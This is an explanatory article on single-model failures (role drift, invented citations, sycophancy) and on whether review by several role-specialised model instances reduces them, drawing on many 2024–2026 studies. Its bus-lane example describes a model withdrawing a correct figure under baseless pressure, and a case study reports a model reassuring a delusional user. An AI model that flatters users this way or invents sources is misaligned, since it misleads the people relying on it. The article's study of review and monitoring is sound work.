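# Failures of a single general-purpose language model, and whether review by several role-specialised models reduces them

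## What changes when review is split among several model instances?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly computing which piece is likely to come next. Companies such as Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes GPT) train these models on very large collections of writing, then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chat assistants are the best-known product, but people also use the same models to draft reports, write software and check work that a model has produced. People often split this checking among several running copies of a model, each with its own role, hoping that they will notice what a single assistant gets wrong.

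### Models, contexts and instances

A model's answers draw on its parameters and its context. The parameters are numbers that store facts and habits from training. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for beginners, calls this store parametric memory. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and counts towards it every message so far, any attached documents and the answer in progress. Several recent Claude models can hold up to a million tokens of context (a token is a word or part of one), but accuracy and recall fall as the context grows.

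The context usually opens with a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before a conversation begins. It can hold rules and background documents. Anthropic's *What is a system prompt?* explains that it can also set a role, meaning the task, stance or character the model should keep to, such as "sceptical reviewer".

An instance is one running session of a model with its own context. Someone who opens two chats with the same version of Claude has two instances of one model. Their parameters are identical, but nothing typed into the first chat reaches the second unless the product saves notes from one conversation and inserts them at the start of the next, as some do. Someone who opens one chat with Claude and another with GPT has two different models, which were trained differently. Engineers often call an instance an "agent" when it has been given a job.

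Suppose a city employee tells a model to act as a sceptical transport analyst and draft a report on bus lanes. Twenty messages later, the drafts read like campaign leaflets. This departure from the assigned role is called role drift. The report also cites a nonexistent 2019 journal article for an 18 percent cut in journey times, which is an unsupported claim, often called a hallucination. The employee then objects to a different, correct figure without evidence, and the model apologises and withdraws it. This is sycophancy, a shift towards what the user seems to believe. If the employee had questioned the nonexistent article instead, the model might have dropped it or defended it with more invented detail.

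### Why people expected split review to work

The employee could ask several new sessions to check the report instead of the same one. Programmers already do this with Anthropic's *Code Review*, an add-on for the company's programming tool Claude Code, which sends each proposed change to five reviewers working in parallel. One checks the change against the project's written instructions, another looks for bugs, and the rest examine the code's history, earlier review comments and the comments inside the code. The add-on gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that score at least 80.

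Much of the appeal of splitting review among model instances comes from human practice. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, points out that peer review and independent auditing are valuable because the checker's judgement is free of the biases that shaped the work. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026), teams of instances listed more of a research paper's limitations than a single pass did, with coverage rising by 4.41 points for a small Llama model and 15.51 for GPT-4o mini. The paper suggests that this is because the staged workflow mirrors peer review. Yet in the same experiments, narrowly specialised roles such as a methodology reviewer or a data reviewer, which most resemble a panel of referees, consistently did worse than broader ones.

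The analogy with human peer review is also looser than it sounds. Two human referees have read different books and made different mistakes, and neither wrote the manuscript. Two instances of one model were trained on exactly the same examples, so they share any errors that training introduced.

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) recommends splitting up complex tasks that involve several considerations. It says models "generally perform better when each consideration is handled by a separate LLM call", or request to a model, because each call can then focus on one aspect. The guide distinguishes sectioning, which breaks a task into independent parts, from voting, which runs the same task several times. In one example of sectioning, one model instance answers a customer while another screens the customer's message for inappropriate requests.

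Schluntz and Zhang drew on work with dozens of teams but gave no measurements for the rule, as Pei Liu (2026) notes in *The More the Better?*, a controlled test of it. Schluntz and Zhang also told readers to add complexity only where it demonstrably improves results. Anthropic restated the rule in *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (March 2026), now saying that separate calls "often" do better. It again gave no data, and it told developers to measure a single instance first.

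Anthropic's other guidance has become more cautious. An older documentation page said the right role could turn Claude into a "virtual domain expert" and significantly improve its work in law or finance. The current *Prompting best practices* says only that a role focuses the model's behaviour and tone. In Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), Cara Phillips describes teams that spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then got equivalent results by improving the prompt to a single instance. Multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single instance for the same task. Phillips still recommends one kind of split, a separate instance that only tests the main instance's work, reasoning that a tester needs little of the history behind that work.

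Kanamarlapudi and K (2026), in *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement*, are among the few researchers who wrote down in advance how much they expected to gain. They predicted that a panel of three specialists, in security, scalability and reliability, would beat a generalist reviewer by 10 to 15 percent on the quality of software designs. The panel won by 1.6 percent, according to scores that other models assigned. Even that small gain can't be clearly attributed to specialisation, because the panel also had more reviewers.

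### Six changes in one

The phrase "role-specialised multi-model review" covers at least six separate changes. The table shows each one in the bus-lane case, with a comparison that would test that change alone.

| What changes | In the bus-lane case | A comparison that changes little else |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | A new session reads the report without the conversation behind it | One model, one review prompt, with and without the earlier conversation |
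| Role description | The prompt calls the reviewer a transport economist | The same prompt with and without that description |
| Share of the checks | One instance checks citations, another checks arithmetic | The same checks, in the same words, in one call or in several |
| Different model | GPT reviews what Claude wrote | The same prompt and material, given to two models of similar ability |
| Withheld information | The reviewer never sees the employee's original request | One reviewer with and without the request |
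| Discussion or merging | Reviewers read one another's findings, or a program pools them | The same first-round findings, before and after discussion or under different pooling rules |

In practice, these changes happen together. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual for adding helper instances to Claude Code, includes a sample code reviewer defined in a file of about ten lines. The file specifies the helper's model, permitted tools and system prompt, and the helper starts in its own context. A developer who sees better reviews after adding the file has changed the role, the context and the tools, and perhaps the model.

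Some of the six changes are hard to separate even in a deliberate experiment. A fresh session hides the earlier conversation, and often the user's request too. Song's fresh-session reviewers saw only the finished work, while the self-reviewing instance also had the request, so the two conditions differed in both respects. Changing the model creates a similar problem, because the new model may be better at reviewing. Song states that none of the study's comparisons isolates the effect of using a different model, and calls for an experiment that varies the author, the reviewer and the context independently.

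Dividing the checks has a similar side effect. Pei Liu gave one instance a credit memo and six requirements to check it against, then gave three instances of the same model the same memo and two requirements each. Each instance in this team had less to check but could not see the other four requirements. On one model, most of the team's mistaken flags came from an instance that objected to a sentence governed by a requirement it had not been shown. Liu therefore added a third arrangement, in which each instance judged two requirements but could read all six.

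Assigning a role can change more than one thing at once. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, warn that removing roles together with agents, calls or context makes the effect of the roles hard to isolate. They therefore deleted only the role instructions from a team of planner, executor and reviewer, and kept the number of instances, their order and the call budget fixed. The team solved mathematics problems and could submit answers to an evaluator that had the solutions. Deleting the roles did not lower the accuracy of first answers, and it helped the team recover from wrong ones, because the reviewer had often withheld approval and the team got no feedback without it. When the researchers kept the role text but forced a submission in every round, recovery on 400 problems with one model rose from 19.8 to 61.3 percent. That run was exploratory, but it suggests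 that the harmful part of the role was the power to block a submission, which has little to do with expertise.

### Why a bundle cannot be credited to its parts

Six components, each present or absent, allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A study that compares ordinary self-review with the full package tests only two of them. If the package scores five points higher, the fresh context may account for all five, or the different model may have added twelve while the role description took away seven. A designer who wants to keep only the useful components can't tell from the overall difference which explanation is correct.

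*More Is Not Always Better* (Ming Liu, 2026) shows how comparing only a full system with a bare model can mislead. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a model (planning instructions, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection) on questions that require several facts. With a small Llama model, the full set scored 0.210 out of 1, and every combination without tools scored below 0.1. Comparing only the full set with the bare model would have made the whole package look worth keeping. Across the 32 combinations, though, tools raised the score by 0.177 on average and planning lowered it by 0.029. In ten repeated runs, tools alone scored 0.233 and the full set 0.177. The additions are not review components and each run used only 100 questions, so the effect sizes should not be carried over to review, but the reason for testing components separately still applies.

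Testing parts one at a time is better, but it can mislead when one part changes the effect of another. Adding self-reflection to tools lowered the small model's score by 0.072 and raised a larger Llama model's score by the same amount. *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (Shernazarov, Basnayake and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work for changing how calls connect and how they differ at the same time. It tests the two separately on labelling emotions in text, always with three calls. On a Qwen model, a chain in which each call revised the last beat a parallel vote by 3.22 points when the calls differed only by random sampling, and by 4.36 when they differed by prompt. When the calls ran on separately trained specialists, the vote won by 2.83 points. On a second model, the chain and the vote nearly tied when specialists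 were used. In these tests, whether a chain beat a vote depended on what was in the chain.

### How to score a reviewer

A reviewer can miss a defect or flag a sound item, and the common measures weigh these two errors differently. For example, if 20 of 100 items are defective, a reviewer might flag 15 of the defective items and 8 of the 80 sound ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (recall) | Share of defective items that the reviewer flags | 15/20 = 75% |
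| False-alarm rate | Share of sound items that the reviewer flags | 8/80 = 10% |
| Precision | Share of flags that point to real defects | 15/23 ≈ 65% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and catch rate | 30/43 ≈ 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the catch rate and the share of sound items passed | (75% + 90%)/2 = 82.5% |

The harmonic mean, 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate), stays low unless both numbers are fairly high. Plain accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, is 87 percent here, but a reviewer that flagged nothing would still score 80 percent. Its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as for a reviewer that flagged everything.

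Precision and F1 also depend on how common defects are. If the 20 defective items and the reviewer's two rates stay the same but the number of sound items rises from 80 to 980, the reviewer raises 98 false alarms. Precision drops to about 13 percent and F1 to about 23, while balanced accuracy stays at 82.5. This matters when interpreting experiments, because researchers usually plant far more errors than ordinary work contains. In Pei Liu's memos, 37 percent of the individual checks had a defect to find. Song acknowledges another problem with planted errors. When a reviewer finds a genuine flaw that nobody planted, it is scored as a false alarm.

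Figures from daily use tend to cover either precision or catch rate, but not both. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which describes a paid service at roughly $15 to $25 a review, reports that the company's engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of findings as incorrect. That is roughly equivalent to a precision above 99 percent, provided that engineers mark the wrong findings they see. The catch rate is unknown because nobody has counted the bugs that both the service and the engineers missed.

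The team must also choose how to merge the reviewers' findings. Suppose a second reviewer also catches 75 percent of defects with a 10 percent false-alarm rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. If the team flags anything that either reviewer flags, it catches 1 − 0.25² ≈ 94 percent of defects and raises false alarms on 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent of sound items. If it requires both to agree, it catches 56 percent of defects and raises false alarms on 1 percent of sound items. But if the second reviewer makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, both rules give the same 75 and 10 percent as one reviewer alone. Correlated errors are mistakes that models share more often than chance would predict, and they are an obvious risk when both reviewers are instances of the same model.

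## Why do models drift from an assigned role?

In the bus-lane example, a model told to write as a sceptical analyst was producing campaign leaflets twenty messages later. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) built an early test of how quickly such drift begins. They made two copies of one chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt. One copy played the user and the other was tested. For each round, the researchers then replaced the user's message with a probe question and recorded the new answer. If the system prompt demanded replies in French, for instance, the probe asked about sightseeing in London, and a short program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. Each of the 100 system prompts had its own scoring program, so the test needed no human raters.

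In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, the tested copy followed its system prompt less and less as the rounds went by. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 drifted too. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's system prompt, although it had seen only the messages written under that prompt. If the partner's instruction was to answer joyfully, the tested copy gradually began to give joyful replies as well. An explanation of drift therefore has to cover both the weakening influence of the model's own instruction and the growing influence of the surrounding text.

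### Attention to the system prompt

Li and colleagues suspected that drift is caused by attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Each layer of the model has many attention heads, which work in parallel. For each new token, every head compares the current position with all the tokens already in the context and gives each of them a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the head mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. Because the total is fixed, new messages can only gain weight at the expense of text already there, including the system prompt.

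In one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model, Li and colleagues found that the share of weight on the system prompt stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one turn and the next. If the head had spread its weight evenly, the share would have declined slightly with every token. A 100-token prompt would have received 10 percent of the weight after 1,000 tokens and 5 percent after 2,000. To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues proved that in a simplified model, generated text stays within the range of internal directions that the prompt already covers. A user's words can add new directions, which widens the range and makes the prompt a smaller part of it.

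These measurements show that drift and falling attention occur together, which is weaker than showing that one causes the other. The researchers therefore tried to reverse the fall with a method they call split-softmax. It picks an exponent k between 0 and 1 and rescales every attention weight α:

- for tokens in the system prompt, new weight = α × πᵏ/π
- for all other tokens, new weight = α × (1 − πᵏ)/(1 − π)

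If the system prompt has 4 percent of the weight and k is 0.5, its share rises to √0.04, or 20 percent. The weight on each system prompt token is multiplied by 5 and the weight on every other token by about 0.83, which keeps the total at 1. When k is 1, the weights stay the same.

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives. One repeats the system prompt before the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three reduced the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test. When the methods reduced accuracy equally, split-softmax generally kept the model at least as close to its instructions as either alternative, but repeating the prompt did better late in the conversation, when drift is worst. The comparison used only five system prompts. It also doesn't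 fully establish why models drift, because putting more weight on an instruction might improve compliance even if fading attention had not caused the drift.

### Drift towards the default assistant

Having two chatbots talk to each other produces an odd conversation and can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the partner. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) replaced the partner with a fixed list of user messages. It assigned seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*, and ran dialogues of just over 100 rounds. Half of the dialogues were interviews about the character's life and opinions, and half were ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans. It cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points and asked the model the same test questions after each cut, so that only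 the preceding conversation differed.

In both kinds of dialogue, the models drifted from the character towards their ordinary manner, and more so when the user was asking for practical help. Their answers to personality questions moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no persona. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the model with the persona from the model without it had fallen by 41 percent. The persona description remained available to the model throughout, since no dialogue came close to filling the context window. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest one tested drifted.

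Some of this drift improved the answers. At the start, models playing a character followed general instructions less well than the same models without one, but in the interview dialogues this gap closed as the character faded. Drift is still a problem when the user needs the role. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a Socratic tutor, meant to teach by asking questions, that gradually starts explaining instead. Its explanations may be correct, but the student no longer has to work anything out. A sceptical reviewer that reverts to a helpful generalist would fail in much the same way. However, the experiment didn't test reviewers, and flamboyant fictional characters may fade differently from a plain professional role.

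### The subject of the conversation

A model can also drift from its default manner. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this manner in the activations of three open models. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and again as the default assistant. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the default assistant. This gave a direction in the space of possible activations, which they call the Assistant Axis. A response's position along it indicates how much the model is behaving like its trained default. Shifting activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name and life story.

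Lu and colleagues tested how conversations move a model along this axis by using other models to simulate users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed within the assistant's normal range when helping with coding and writing, but moved far out of it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The results were sometimes harmful. In one case study, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B told a user with growing delusions about AI sentience that they were not losing touch with reality.

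The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position, but it was a poor predictor of how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend more on the latest message than on a steady build-up over successive turns. Checklist requests and technical questions tended to keep the model at the assistant end, and in one conversation such questions brought it back there. Conversation length may still matter indirectly, because long emotional conversations produce more emotional messages.

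These results are fairly reassuring for ordinary review work, since checking a report is more like coding and editing than therapy. But the axis measures distance from the default assistant, and the city employee had asked for a more specific role. Roles such as "reviewer" and "evaluator" are already near the assistant end. A model that drifted from sceptical analyst to agreeable helper could also be near that end, and the axis would then show no drift.

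### Drift in real coding sessions

The experiments so far used staged conversations. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real working sessions from 29 volunteers who used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, mostly to write software. The longest had 2,484 user turns. Asking test questions during a session would change what came next, so the researchers copied the context at a chosen point, added a question to the copy and discarded the copy after the model answered, a method they call snapshot-then-probe. The questions, such as one about the model's favourite programming language, had little to do with the work in progress.

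A judge model, which scores other models' answers, rated each reply from 0 to 3. A reply that disclaimed personal preferences and then compared languages got a 3, and one that simply declared for Python got a 0. Any long context might change the answers, so Ding and colleagues also asked every question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap at a given point t is the average difference over the set of questions P:

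Δ(t) = (1/|P|) × Σ (score after filler − score after the real session)

A positive gap means the real session made the model sound less like a standard assistant. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83.

The researchers measured 23 models from ten organisations on one long Claude Code session, nearly all at 12 points. Seventeen had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither the maker nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted which models would drift. Among Anthropic's models, the gap ranged from −0.05 for Opus 4.1 to 0.83 for Haiku 4.5. Simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, produced essentially no gap.

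If drift came from slow dilution of the original instructions, the gap should start near zero and grow. Ding and colleagues tested this on four Claude models by taking closely spaced samples at the start of the session. An agent step is a single action, such as reading a file or running a command.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
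| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |

Three of the four had most of their eventual gap within 25 steps, though each value is uncertain by about ±0.4. Across all 57 sessions, tested with the newer Sonnet 5, the gap was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. Compaction, in which the tool condenses the conversation to free up space, made little difference, with an average change of −0.03 over 169 compactions.

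A shuffled or unrelated session shifted the answers about as much as the real one did, so the particular history seems to matter less than the presence of real working dialogue. Models may imitate the manner of the surrounding text, which would also explain why Li and colleagues' chatbots took on each other's instructions.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found a similar pull in 20-turn debates where one instance supported a proposition and the other opposed it. Two instances of the same model settled into a style typical of that model whatever the topic, even without opposing roles. Different models influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku's partners tended to pick up its habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. A debater can adopt its partner's style and still argue its own side. But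 Ko and Geiping also cite earlier work in which debaters fell back on the model's own biases regardless of the side assigned, so a reviewer might abandon its stance even without a long conversation.

### What the style score leaves out

The ContextEcho score has serious limits as a measure of role drift. It records whether a model talks about itself in the approved way, which is different from how well it does its job. A coding assistant that says it has a favourite language may still write excellent code. The size of the gap also depends on which model judges. For Sonnet 5 across all the sessions, the main judge found an average gap of about 0.17, but five judge models ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, and their consensus was only 0.04. Differences between models were steadier. In a September 2026 extension, Anthropic's Opus 5 drifted most, by 1.20 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6 barely drifted. In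 the 23-model comparison, every model read a transcript written by Claude, so for other companies' models the score measures a reaction to another model's style.

Ding and colleagues therefore also looked at practical effects. At 25 points in the session, they asked three models for the next tool call and compared its arguments with those in the original transcript. The models matched the transcript better after the real session than after an equally long session from an unrelated task. For Sonnet 4.6, nearly all the gain came at points where the recent work and the next step were the same type of task. The file paths and error messages in the context probably caused the improvement, not the drift. When the researchers counted missing or unreadable calls as failures, the improvement remained statistically clear for only one model.

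In plain chat without tools, the researchers asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting. Claude models broke this format more often after the real session than after filler, and their answers were typically 2.3 to 7.9 times as long. Models from several other companies kept to the format but also wrote much more. In a test on Sonnet 4.6, the real session had no effect when the request specified the output exactly, such as a one-word answer.

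The style score poorly predicted how much longer the answers became. Opus 4.1 showed no drift on the questions, yet its answers grew nearly eightfold, while Haiku 4.5 drifted the most of the four Claude models and its answers grew the least. Someone who needs short, structured findings from a reviewer would do better to test the output format directly than to ask the reviewer about itself.

### Remedies that need no second model

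*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to counter drift by reminding the model of its role. It used 1,200 conversations with four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated the strength of the symptoms from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns, which shows that recent models can still drift from a role.

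Repeating the full persona description slowed the later decline by 35 to 38 percent, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 percent. The benefit was short-lived, perhaps because the researchers removed each reminder from the context after one reply. When they repeated the description on a fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals that included a repetition and fell by an average of 5.2 over the others. The 5.2-point drop includes the steep early decline before any reminder, so it somewhat overstates how much scores fell after a reminder was removed.

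Sending reminders only after signs of drift worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule. The adaptive version sent a reminder whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value, which usually meant four or five reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Leins and colleagues suggest that such a trigger inherently comes too late, because the model has to drift before a reminder is sent.

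Their most successful method reduced the decline by 87 percent, but it used a second model as a monitor. The monitor read the persona, the latest messages and the item-by-item ratings, then wrote a short instruction about whichever behaviours had slipped. The improvement may be overstated, because the same judges provided the ratings that guided the corrections and measured success. It still suggests that specific corrections work better than general ones. The city employee could try this without a monitor by telling the model that it has stopped questioning the transport department's figures.

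Ding and colleagues tested inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens that reminds the model it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then demonstrates a one-line answer. On Sonnet 5, this raised the average style score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3, and the effect remained 100 messages later. Exchanges of the same shape on unrelated matters, such as unit conversion, reached about 2. Stating the instruction at the start of the context and again just before the question reached 2.99. These scores are inflated because the inserted text instructs the model not to have preferences and the test questions are about its preferences. On four output formats not demonstrated in the original exchange, that exchange raised compliance from 82 to 90 percent, but the unit-conversion exchange did almost as well.

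Where the instruction sits also seems to matter, though the evidence conflicts. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) distinguishes a persona's presence in the conversation from its place in the system prompt. It describes the system prompt as a particularly robust anchor, and argues that without it a model's identity depends on how the conversation goes. In Ding and colleagues' tests on four Claude models, however, the identity reminder in the system prompt worked slightly less well than the exchange inserted late in the conversation. The findings are compatible if a standing instruction generally maintains the role while a recent one has more influence on the next reply. That would favour using both kinds of instruction to assign a role.

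Developers who can reach a model's internals have another option. Lu and colleagues' activation capping lets a model move freely along the Assistant Axis until it falls below a set limit, then pushes it back. If h is the model's activation at some layer, v the axis and τ the limit, the rule is:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis. Suppose v has length 1 and the limit is 2. At position 3, the minimum is 0, so the rule changes nothing. At position 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the rule adds 1.5 lengths of v, moving the model to 2. Lu and colleagues applied this rule at 8 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B. When prompts told the models to play characters willing to help with harmful requests, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent. It did not lower overall performance on four tests of ability.

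Capping suits a company that wants its assistant to remain an assistant. It would do little for the bus-lane analyst, because it holds the model to its default rather than to a role the user has assigned. It may not even restore the default speaking style. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back along the same axis at a single layer, the style score got slightly worse.

Opening a new session also needs no second model, and it removes the accumulated conversation completely. However, drift began early in the coding sessions, and a few steps of somebody else's transcript were enough to change how some models answered. The employee would therefore be wise to give a new reviewer the finished report without the conversation that produced it.

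## Why do models make unsupported claims with confidence?

A model can invent a source in its first reply, before any conversation has built up, so opening a new session would not have kept the nonexistent 2019 journal article out of the bus-lane report. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year, and two named the wrong university.

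The paper, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives two causes for such answers. The first is pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. For purely statistical reasons, this leads it to produce some false statements. The second is that the usual tests reward guessing, although later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

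A base model is a model that has been through pretraining only. Kalai and colleagues show that it will make errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their argument compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible false ones picked at random. Any base model can take this quiz. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, its answer counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The theorem is:

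share of false statements when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability of the statements above the threshold under the model and their total probability in the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from adding two kinds of quiz error. Suppose the model accepts 10 percent of the false statements. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 10 percent of what the model writes. Suppose it also rejects 10 percent of the true statements. A calibrated model then puts only about 90 percent of its probability above the threshold. The other 10 percent is on statements below it, few of which can be true because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The model therefore gets 10 percent of the quiz wrong, but about 20 percent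 of what it writes is false.

For birthdays, the |V|/|E| term is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Ordinary pretraining also keeps δ small, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would make them fit the training text better.

Models have the most trouble with facts that follow no pattern. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so it must have seen that birthday in its training text. Kalai and colleagues use the number of such facts a model has seen only once to estimate how many it has never seen. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of observations in a sample that occur only once estimates the chance that the next observation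 will be new.

The 20 percent is approximate because the formal bound subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, or about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million. In practice, models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong but are unreliable on facts that appeared only once in the training data, such as in an obituary. The title, year and findings of a minor transport study are probably closer to the second kind of fact.

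Some errors have causes other than rare facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Counting letters is awkward for models because they process text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models also repeat mistakes from their training text.

The theorem does not make invented facts inevitable in a finished product. A program could answer questions from a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. It would no longer imitate the training text faithfully, but users don't need it to. The theory also doesn't explain how to recognise an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a "fact" was anything that could occur in the kind of documents used for training, so a true statement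 that could never appear there would count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper allows any set of statements to be labelled as errors, but a reviewer still has to find out which statements are errors.

### Why guessing survives further training

Developers train base models further, partly to stop them stating falsehoods, and then compare the resulting models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 60 percent sure of its answers would score an average of 0.6 points per question by answering and 0 by declining. Guessing scores better on average than declining even at 1 percent confidence. A precise date such as 30 September can also earn a point where "sometime in autumn" would not.

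Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer containing invented facts.

Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering, and to score it accordingly. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect:

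p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 60 percent confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds.

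| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary benchmark) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

Kalai and colleagues want to add these penalties to the main benchmarks. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little effect if cautious models still scored lower on all the other benchmarks.

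The arithmetic behind the scoring argument is sound, but the argument is less secure as an explanation of why today's models guess. The paper supports that explanation with the survey of benchmarks rather than an experiment that trains one model under both scoring rules. Benchmarks also differ from the rewards used in training, although developers have an obvious interest in models that score well.

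The paper reprints OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which are evidence that later training can damage calibration. Before reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, the probability that the model gave to an option was close to how often that option was right. Afterwards the match was worse. Chat users normally don't see these internal probabilities, and the results don't show whether a model that writes "I'm certain" is right more often than one that writes "I think".

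### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing directly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge in fields including law, health, business and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 3,000 questions, which models answer once each, in their own words and without tools such as web search. The firm defines its hallucination rate as:

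wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort in November 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports late October rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

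The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it can be high even when few of the model's answers are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 percent of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and has a net score of 67. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained at the test's launch that the net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Fable must therefore be wrong on about 12 questions in 100, and it declines or only partly answers the other 9. That makes its hallucination rate roughly 12/21, or 57 percent.

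It is easy to mistake a hallucination rate for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that Google's model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the 4.2 percent applies only to the other 40, which means fewer than two wrong answers.

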